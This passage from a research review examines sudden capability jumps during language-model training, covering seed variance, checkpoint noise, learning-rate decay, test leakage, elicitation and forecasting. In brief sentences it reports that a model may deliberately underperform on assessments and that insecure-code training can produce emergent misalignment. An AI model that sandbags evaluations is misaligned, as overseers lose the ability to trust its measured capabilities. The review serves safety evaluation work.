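In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which an internal measure changed first and researchers already knew what to measure. They trained BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words. Earlier work on finished BERT models had found attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. Chen and colleagues called this syntactic attention structure and scored it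 by how often the heads' strongest links matched a standard grammatical analysis of the sentence.

In all three of their runs, that score rose sharply during a steep fall in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the models began to do well on BLiMP, a grammar test. Each BLiMP item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, and the model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The same abrupt changes appeared when Chen and colleagues measured both the score and BLiMP performance on continuous scales, and when they plotted them against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

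They also tested whether the structure was necessary by adding a penalty that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. In those runs, the structure did not form and the jump in grammar did not occur.

The warning was real but short, because both changes happened within about 10,000 steps of a run planned for a million. A developer tracking the measure could have known that a grammar gain was close, but not how large it would be. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of the structure were no better at grammar.

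### The same skill at different times, or never

Chen and colleagues' three runs changed at almost the same point in training. For other skills, the timing depends heavily on the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and often the order of its training text.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models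 at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain these jumps.

Baherwani and colleagues then looked at what the model lacked just before the jump. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the ability. The earlier checkpoint apparently already had everything else the task needed. Relying on a low score is therefore risky, because a model that fails a test may be only a few attention patterns away from passing it.

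In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran many more seeds. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one high and one low. If they followed one seed number from size to size, as most scaling studies do, they could get either steady improvement or a large jump, depending on the seed.

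Zhao and colleagues found the same split into two clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch dozens of times would have been too expensive, so they randomised its last layers 80 times and continued training each version on news text mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. One cluster ended near 0 percent on MMLU because those models had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The other scored 25 percent, the rate for guessing, or higher. All 80 versions of a model three times as large scored around the guessing rate or above. Much of the split therefore reflects answer format and doesn't show that half the models had the knowledge and half did not. The two clusters remained when they measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, but the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth hump.

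This makes it hard to forecast a single run. Suppose that a skill appears in half of all runs, and that runs with it score about 70 while runs without it score about 10. The average is 40. A developer who forecasts 40, with a range of 33 to 47, will be wrong every time, and half of the runs will exceed the forecast even though nothing unusual happened in them. A better forecast would give even odds of about 10 and about 70. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend predicting the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately.

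The chance that a skill appears in a training run is hard to estimate from a few small runs. If that chance is one in five, a developer who makes five trial runs will miss the skill about a third of the time. The real run is also larger than the trial runs, so the chance there will probably be different.

### Gains that disappear and return

Baherwani and colleagues checked that their models kept a skill once they had learned it, but other skills come and go during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests on checkpoints of OLMo3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, at 8 and 70 billion. In each test, following a shallow pattern leads to a wrong answer. In one, the prompt shows three solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of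 the correct 8.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 was right 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. They saw similar swings on trick questions, on claims that sound true but are false, and on film reviews where the examples in the prompt deliberately swapped the labels "positive" and "negative".

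Wen and colleagues ran several checks for measurement noise, the most obvious explanation for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary datasets rose smoothly through the same checkpoints. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the two answers, so a scoring cutoff had not created them. One extra training step, even a very large one, hardly changed a checkpoint's behaviour, and averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general methods compete for limited space in the model, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which kind the model uses. In a small experiment, they could keep the model using either kind by choosing which text it trained on next.

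The model's scores on ordinary maths problems held up at 2.19 trillion tokens, so its zero there doesn't mean it had forgotten how to subtract. The change was in which of the two methods it used when the prompt put them in conflict. Scores on different tests also didn't move together closely. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43, though it tended to be higher in larger models.

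Still, a developer who had tested only the last two of those three checkpoints would have seen a leap of more than 80 points. A halt then would have been a response to an ability the model had already had 40 billion tokens earlier. A developer could just as easily make the opposite mistake by testing the next checkpoint after a surprising gain, finding the gain gone, and calling it a false alarm, when the gain was real and may return.

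Some of the swings matter directly for safety. Training a model on insecure computer code can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects. When Wen and colleagues gave different checkpoints this training, the strength of the effect varied abruptly between them. After further training, a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens was better than the final one at carrying maths training over to science questions and at resisting a technique for getting around refusals.

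### Jumps during reinforcement learning

There is reason to expect long plateaus followed by steep climbs in the RL stage. Many current methods have the model attempt each problem several times, then strengthen whatever distinguishes the successful attempts from the failures. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. As the model improves, more groups of attempts include a success, so it learns faster. With 16 attempts per group, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will have at least one success in only 1.6 percent of groups. At one in 100 the figure is 15 percent, and at one in 20 it is 56 percent.

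In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles in a programming language they invented so that no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts per puzzle, and ordinary RL brought no improvement. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01 percent of programs were fully correct, and they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1 percent for about 450 more steps, or some 350,000 attempts, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

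In another experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to 70 percent. The model also improved on problems that combined two features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box and gravity, going from almost no successes to a success rate of 60–70 percent. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a very different idea. A sudden gain on one RL task can therefore be a reason to retest the model on related tasks.

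Partial credit may not be a reliable source of the early warning that the pass rate lacks. In Sun and colleagues' results, partial credit rose a little and then stalled before the big jump, but it did the same on a harder family of puzzles where full solutions never came.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when such jumps occur. It analyses a simplified one-layer transformer learning to carry out chains of steps, where longer chains are harder. If the training set includes chains of many lengths with small gaps between them, mastering each length helps the model start learning the next, and the reward rises smoothly. If the gaps are large, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The paper's experiments with multiplication fitted the theory. Training on numbers of every size produced steady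 progress, while leaving out some sizes produced delays, jumps and sometimes permanent plateaus.

This is useful because a developer can examine the spread of difficulty before the run begins. But difficulty is not the only factor. Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of intermediate puzzle, about equally hard, as stepping stones to the family that the model could not solve. The model almost completely mastered the family after training on one kind but plateaued at a low level with the other, apparently because only the first required pattern matching similar to the family's.

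A model can also start solving some problems and stop solving others while its overall score barely changes. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024 maths problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right. At the step with the most new solutions, about 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved, a net gain of about four. Many of these changes may be due to chance. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of 64 attempts will succeed 47 percent of the time, so the problem would often switch between solved and unsolved even if the model stayed the same.

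Zhu and colleagues found a possible warning sign. In failed attempts at problems that the model was about to solve, a larger share of its uncertainty about the next token was in the first fifth of the answer. The groups they compared overlapped, the run had ten steps, and they used the difference to speed up learning rather than to forecast jumps. But a developer could compute this measure during training because, unlike Nanda and colleagues' measures, it doesn't require knowledge of the finished mechanism.

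### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and the evidence about causes comes from much smaller ones. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took much manual work and that their measures are specific to one task. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold above 1 billion parameters or for more sophisticated skills. The induction-head transition occurs in larger models too, but only 1 to 2 percent of the way through training, long before a test for dangerous capabilities would detect much.

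There is some reason to expect fewer surprises on a given task as models grow. Larger Pythia models learned each task earlier and more reliably, and the larger Qwen model did not split into successes and complete failures as the smaller one had. But repeating digits is trivial for a frontier model. Its developers worry about the hardest things it might do, and it may be as unreliable on those as a 14-million-parameter model is with digits. Wen and colleagues' results support this possibility, since their larger models still hopped between modes, but only on harder tasks.

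Whether a jump shows also depends on the breadth of the test. Baherwani and colleagues favour a theory in which the overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over a huge number of small jumps at different times. A broad benchmark should look smooth for the same reason. A test of one narrow skill, such as a single difficult step in a cyberattack, averages over far fewer jumps, so a jump is more likely to show.

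In the RL stage, the clearest jumps come from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on one kind of puzzle at a time. A frontier developer trains on many kinds of problems, and under Huang and colleagues' theory this variety should smooth progress if the difficulties are evenly spread. Sun and colleagues warn that the easier problems in a large mixture also hide what happens on the hardest ones. If a model suddenly solves a family of problems that makes up 1 percent of a test, its overall score rises by at most one percentage point. To see the jump, the developer would have to identify the problems the model has never solved and track them separately.

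## Telling a real gain from a change in testing or training conditions

A surprising score does not always mean that the model has just learned something. The gain is false if the score is a fluke or the model saw the test questions during training. Sometimes the gain is real but planned, because the engineers have just lowered the learning rate or changed the training text. The model may also have had the ability for weeks, and only a better prompt or a repaired test revealed it.

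If the gain is false, so is the first premise of the argument for halting, that the model can do something new. If the gain was planned, the first premise holds but the second should not, because anyone who knew the training schedule could have predicted it. If the ability is old, the first premise is again false, but the ability may be just as dangerous as a new one, and stopping the run would do nothing about the earlier checkpoints that already have it.

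### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Chance affects scores in two ways. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can score differently when it is tested again. On a test of 41 tasks with one attempt each, a model with a 50% chance of passing each task would often score 8 points above or below its average. The weights also change between checkpoints, which flips some borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Rerunning the test on one checkpoint reveals the noise from random word choice but not the noise from weight changes.

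In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured checkpoint noise in OLMo 2, a family of open models. They tested the last 30 checkpoints of each model, spaced 1,000 training steps apart. Their measure of noise, shown in the table, is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
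|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MATH 500 (competition maths) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

To turn these into points, suppose that a 32-billion-parameter model averages 40 on MATH 500. Its scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 5 points. If the same model averages 75 on MMLU, the standard deviation of the difference is only 1.3 points. A 5-point rise is unremarkable on MATH 500 but very unlikely to be chance on MMLU. Neither test is noisy enough for a model of this size to explain a 20-point rise, though mode-hopping can produce much larger swings on some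 tests.

A longer test doesn't necessarily reduce checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues built a machine-written test with about 30,000 questions, and it had more checkpoint noise than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, an easier version of the science test. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints and averaging their scores works better. Five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate of the noise on almost every benchmark, and 20 usually gave an estimate within 20 percent of the value from all 30.

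Evaluators can also measure the model's loss on the text of the right answer, which Heineman and colleagues express in bits per byte. For models with 1 billion parameters, this raised the ratio of signal (the spread of scores between different models) to noise from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. If accuracy jumps while this smoother measure barely changes, evaluators should suspect noise or a scoring effect before a new ability.

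### A planned fall in the learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. A high rate speeds up progress but makes the weights keep overshooting good values. Lowering the rate near the end of training, called decay or annealing, lets the weights settle. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the loss falls much faster during decay than in the rest of training. Developers take advantage of this by saving their best training text for the end, which makes it hard to tell how much of a late gain comes from the learning rate.

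*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports what happened when Meta annealed models on the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection behind MATH 500. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores on separate validation problems improved by 24.0 percent and 6.4 percent, respectively, while the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible. Meta attributed the difference to the large model already reasoning well enough not to need such specific practice. The figures combine the effects of lowering the learning rate and training on the practice problems, but they show that a large gain in a small model can be a poor guide to what the same procedure will do to a large one.

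A more recent case separates the effect of lowering the learning rate from that of changing the training text. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open Japanese models whose learning rate was constant for most of training. The developers made three branches from the first phase of the 8-billion-parameter model's training and lowered the learning rate to zero in each, and scores rose rapidly every time the decay began. In the second phase, scores climbed gradually for almost 4 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the final decay started, after about 10 trillion tokens in all. The rise was especially large on GSM8K and a set of reasoning tasks. The mix of training text had stayed the same since the second phase began, so new text can't explain the sharp rise.

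That final decay took up only the last 4 percent of training. A forecast that extended the previous trend would have been too low, but the three earlier branches gave reason to expect a jump. A gain like this is a real increase in what the model can do, but it is weak evidence that anything strange has happened.

Often several things change at once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a drop in loss at the start of learning-rate decay, when the model's developers also switched to a new mix of text and doubled the length of the passages. They acknowledge that the loss curve does not show how much each change contributed.

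The score of an ordinary mid-run checkpoint can understate what the model could do after a little more training with learning-rate decay. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the successor to OLMo 2, makes the same point about measuring progress during a run. Developers can get a fairer comparison by copying each checkpoint and training the copy with a decaying learning rate before testing it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter model, training each copy on 5 billion tokens during the decay. Olmo's developers found that this took too much compute to do regularly for their 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints instead.

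Averaging weights can also raise a score. When Olmo's developers merged two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model from the last part of its pretraining, the merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on maths than the two originals. An evaluator who compares a merged checkpoint with an unmerged one may therefore see a small gain that neither original run produced.

The advantage from learning rate decay does not always last. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained with decay scored best before fine-tuning on example answers, but models trained at a constant learning rate did better afterwards. A jump during decay may therefore be a poor predictor of how the finished model will compare with other models.

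### New training text and leaked questions

Changing the training text can move scores much more than noise does. *Olmo 3* compares two versions of a 100-billion-token training stage, both with a falling learning rate. One favoured maths, programming and worked reasoning, and the other web text and question answering.

| Average score | Maths and programming mix | Question-answering mix |
|---|---|---|
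| Maths | 60.8 | 27.5 |
| Programming | 35.6 | 11.9 |
| Multiple choice outside science | 69.6 | 78.1 |

A developer who switched from general text to the first mix could see maths scores rise by about 30 points. The model would really be better at maths, but the developer could find the reason in the training log. The fall in other subjects is also a clue, since a general improvement should not make the model worse at them.

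The size of such a gain depends on the comparison. In one of Olmo's short trials, a maths dataset raised GSM8K by 38.2 points over the score before the trial, but that figure includes the effect of the falling learning rate. A better-controlled trial compared two copies of a model after the learning rate of each had decayed over 5 billion tokens, one trained on web text alone and the other with reasoning examples added. The copy with reasoning examples scored higher on GSM8K (26.8 against 18.4) and HumanEval (19.5 against 7.9), but slightly lower on MMLU (53.7 against 55.2). An evaluator can make a similar comparison by training the old checkpoint further on the old text for as long as the new one trained on the new text.

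New text can also suit a particular test without making the model much more capable in general. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the vocabulary of a training collection matches that of a test:

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the fraction of words in the test that are w, P(w) is the same fraction for the training text, and the sum runs over every word in the test. The mismatch is lowest when the training text uses those words in the same proportions as the test.

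Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in a large web collection by how much they reduced the mismatch with seven tests. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens each, drawn from the whole collection or from the best-matching 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 points for each bit of mismatch removed, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious of a jump on familiar benchmarks that does not appear on other tests of the same ability.

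Leakage is more serious, because the test questions are in the training text. Olmo's developers found complete validation or test sets in existing datasets. To measure the effect, they trained one model on the original text and another on a cleaned version, again for 100 billion tokens. Cleaning substantially lowered scores on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, and on a maths test. The loss of memorised answers may not explain the whole fall, because cleaning also removed legitimate practice questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP.

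Leaked questions do not always inflate scores. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on cleaned text did better on it, probably because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. An evaluator who finds a leak still has to show that it caused the gain.

A search that finds no leaked questions is not conclusive either. Olmo's software searches for matching runs of words, and its first version missed leaked questions from DROP and SQuAD because of processing errors. Writing new questions, as OpenAI did for Astra, is a better check. Evaluators should not assume that leakage explains every high score, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that leakage had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, and found no clear evidence of it.

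Leakage can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. *Olmo 3* warns that when a model has already seen the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can improve its score as much as rewards for correct answers.

### Learning how to answer

A model that can answer a question correctly can still get no credit if its answer isn't in the format the grading software expects. Once it learns the format, its score can jump. The Qwen models that scored near zero in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are one example.

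Olmo's developers found a more extreme case when they added example conversations to the training text. One version used special markers to separate the turns. Models trained on it kept printing the markers during tests, and their score on GSM8K, a maths test, fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. *Olmo 3* attributes the collapse mainly to the grading software, which could no longer pick out the answers. If a later checkpoint had stopped printing the markers, its score would have risen by almost 50 points without any improvement in its maths.

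The problem can affect one version of a test and not another. In the same report, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 95.8 on CoQA, a reading test, when it chose from a list of answers and 12.4 when it had to write them. Multiple choice is easier, but Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.4 and 74.1 on the same two versions, so most of Gemma's gap probably comes from the way it writes its answers.

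The evaluator should first read some of the raw answers from both checkpoints and count how many the software failed to grade. For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option, instead of asking for a letter. Heineman and colleagues use both scoring methods because their small models do no better than chance when picking a letter. If the older checkpoint does well when scored on the full text, it already had most of the knowledge.

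That means the model had the ability before the gain appeared, and skilled users may already have been able to work around the problem, for instance by putting a few correctly formatted answers in the prompt. A model that answers properly without this help is still more useful to someone who would not know how to do that.

### Better prompts, tools and repaired tests

Evaluators also improve their methods during a training run, for example by writing clearer prompts, giving the model a web browser or letting it make more attempts. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, notes that a model that fails an assessment with today's tools may pass it with better ones, even if its weights stay the same.

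Faults in the test software can hide just as much of a model's ability. *Olmo 3* reports that IBM's Granite 3.3 8B scores 0.0 on HumanEval, 22.3 on the same problems adapted to other programming languages, and 48.5 on MBPP. A model that writes short programs that well is unlikely to fail every HumanEval problem for lack of skill. The zero seems to come from a mismatch between the model and the test set-up, and fixing it would probably raise the score by tens of points at once. *Olmo 3* also cites earlier research in which correcting the prompt template improved scores more than reinforcement learning (RL) did. Someone who corrected the template between two RL checkpoints could easily attribute the whole gain to training.

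Post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, is also partly elicitation. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best results developers had achieved by post-training models of similar compute. The base models were already close to those results on knowledge tests but far below them on hard maths and following instructions. A large jump in maths is therefore normal in a model's first test after post-training, but a similar jump on a knowledge test needs another explanation. The comparison does not show that base models already have all the missing maths ability, because post-training also teaches new skills and the best results come from the most successful teams.

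An evaluator needs to run both checkpoints with both set-ups to separate a change in the model from a change in the test. Suppose the old checkpoint scored 30 with the old prompt and tools, and the new checkpoint scores 52 with a new prompt and tools. If the old checkpoint scores 50 with the new set-up, nearly all of the gain comes from the new prompt and tools. If it scores 31, and the new checkpoint scores 51 with the old set-up, nearly all of the gain comes from the model. Intermediate results are possible because some tools help only a model that is good enough to use them.

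If an ability turns out to be old, the developer would still have to retest earlier checkpoints and any released models built from them, because it may have chosen their safeguards based on scores that were too low. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, since they can come from a faulty test or a model that is deliberately underperforming. Fixing either problem would make the next score look like a jump.

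### A checklist for the evaluator

Few developers publish how long these checks take. The estimates below come from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so a frontier developer may need longer, especially for tests in which the model works on a task for hours.

1. Rerun the test on the same checkpoint with new random samples and everything else unchanged. An automated test should take minutes to hours. Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 chip-hours to produce about 900,000 benchmark results, or roughly six minutes on one chip for each, though most of their models were small.

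2. Test the neighbouring checkpoints, ideally at least five, and measure the loss on the right answers as well as accuracy. If the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints and has spare chips, it can test them all at the same time. Later ones take longer because the model has to reach them. At the speed that *Olmo 3* gives for its 32-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, 1,000 training steps take a little over an hour. If the gain has vanished at the next checkpoint, that alone does not prove it was noise, because of mode-hopping.

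3. Use questions that the model cannot have seen. This takes hours if the developer has kept a set in reserve. Writing good new ones can take days or weeks. OpenAI built its new test for Astra within three and a half weeks.

4. Hold elicitation fixed by running both checkpoints with both the old and new prompts, tools and grading software, and read a sample of the answers. For automated tests, this should take from a few hours to a few days.

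5. Inspect the training log for changes in the learning rate, training text, passage length or reward, and check whether the new checkpoint is a merger of several others. Reading the log may take only minutes, so someone can start while the first tests are running. If several things changed together, the developer may need to train a copy of the old checkpoint without one of the changes. A trial of 10 billion tokens would take about an hour and a half at Olmo 3's speed, but it would need as many chips as the run itself.

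The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish a whole assessment within days if it relies mostly on automated benchmarks. It estimates a few days to a couple of weeks for assessing whether a model removes an obstacle to serious harm, or longer if the first results need deeper investigation. These assessments cover more than whether a gain is real, so the times are closer to an upper limit for the first premise.

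A developer with saved checkpoints, unused test questions, a fixed test set-up and spare chips could probably settle that premise for an automated test in a day or two. Without these, or when the evidence depends on experts' judgement, it would realistically take a week or more. Meanwhile, a run like that of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would complete 2 or 3 percent of its pretraining each day.

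## How well downstream capabilities can be forecast

A developer who has confirmed that a gain is real still has to judge how surprising it is. A miss of 15 points needs an explanation if the developer's forecasts for that test are usually within two points, but it is weak evidence about the model if they are often wrong by 15. The second premise of the argument for halting, that the gain exceeded a trustworthy forecast, therefore depends on the forecaster's record, which varies greatly between kinds of task.

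### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early attempt. OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. To do this, it fitted a scaling law to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The scaling law included a constant for irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

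The company also tried to predict something people care about more, the share of attempts that pass on the programming test HumanEval. Here it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and assumed that

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

where C is compute and α and k are fitted constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training finished. The one for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

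OpenAI restricted the forecast to problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve, because nobody can fit a curve to a pass rate too low to measure. This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes the problems on which a new ability would be most visible. The result shows that a developer can forecast the growth of an ability it can already detect, even across a thousandfold increase in compute.

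OpenAI also gave performance on Hindsight Neglect as an example of what it could not predict. In this test, the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

### A forecast in two steps

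Many later forecasters split the job in two. They first predict the loss from compute, then the test score from the loss:

L = c + a × C⁻ᵇ

score = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The first formula is the scaling law, where c is the irreducible loss. The second is an S-shaped logistic curve that starts near s₀, the score for guessing, and rises towards a ceiling s₁ as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between s₀ and s₁, and k sets how steep the rise is.

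Suppose a developer measures compute, C, in units of 10²¹ operations, and its small runs give L = 1.7 + 0.8 × C⁻⁰·¹. The test has four options per question, so s₀ is 25 percent. The ceiling is 100 percent, k is 10 and L₀ is 2.25.

| Run | Compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 2.97 | 25% |
| Small | 0.1 | 2.71 | 26% |
| Small | 1 | 2.50 | 31% |
| Planned | 100 | 2.20 | 71% |

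Someone using the two-step forecast would have expected the planned run to score 71 percent, while someone who extended the three small scores by eye might have guessed 40 percent and been surprised by the result.

But the two-step forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the predicted loss is wrong by 0.05, or about 2 percent, the planned run's score could be anywhere from 62 to 79 percent. The midpoint L₀ is also uncertain, because all three small runs lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Moving it to 2.20 or 2.30 changes the expected score of the largest of these runs only from 31 percent to 29 or 34, a difference that a 300-question test could easily miss. If both errors push the forecast in the same direction, the planned run could score anywhere from 52 to 86 percent, so in this example a forecast of 71 percent, give or take 5 points, would be far too precise.

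### Losing the signal between loss and score

The second step has a deeper problem on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced it through the scoring calculation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and a dozen well-known benchmarks. At every stage of the calculation, they measured how closely the score on each question rose with training compute.

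The calculation starts with the log-probability the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. The software converts this into a probability and divides it by the total probability of the listed options. It then gives the model a point if the right option has the highest probability of those listed.

On ARC Challenge, a school science test, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40 percent when the right answer was scored relative to the other options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

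Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a developer has to predict the probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. The model is scored correct because the right option is more probable. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. The probability of the right answer has doubled, so the loss on it is much lower, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

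The Brier score did not solve this, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters might be able to fit separate scaling laws for those probabilities.

These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands. If the probabilities of wrong answers fluctuate independently across questions, much of the noise cancels out. The average remains hard to predict when many questions share a plausible wrong answer, or when the model's probabilities for the answer options shift in the same way across many questions.

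### How often the simple curve works

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see whether average scores followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. They did on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, were too noisy to use or fell as models improved.

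The trend could also depend on choices that seem minor, such as which text developers use to measure loss. They need a common text to compare models trained on different collections. Lourie and colleagues compared two training collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The models trained on RedPajama appeared to reach good scores sooner than those trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4, but later when it was measured on computer code.

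They then compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores in one study rose and fell as the loss improved, while the other study found a clean trend. The studies differed in model design, question format and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

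The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks would look more regular with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also counted S-shaped jumps as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, although a logistic curve can describe them afterwards. The 39 percent therefore better indicates how often a forecaster can trust the simplest curve than how many abilities are unpredictable in principle. The curve's reliability matters more to a developer deciding whether a missed forecast is alarming. The developer should expect misses on many tasks unless it has already shown that its curve works on them.

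### Forecasting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that much of this pessimism comes from the two-step method. Their team at Apple ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted scores to compute without going through the loss:

−ln Q = A / C^α

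Q is the score rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If Q is 0.20 at one level of compute and 0.30 at ten times as much, −ln Q has fallen by about a quarter, from 1.61 to 1.20. Another tenfold increase cuts it by the same proportion, to 0.90, which gives a Q of 0.41.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a curve to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks.

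| Benchmark | Average miss, in points | Miss as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5.6 | 9.7% |

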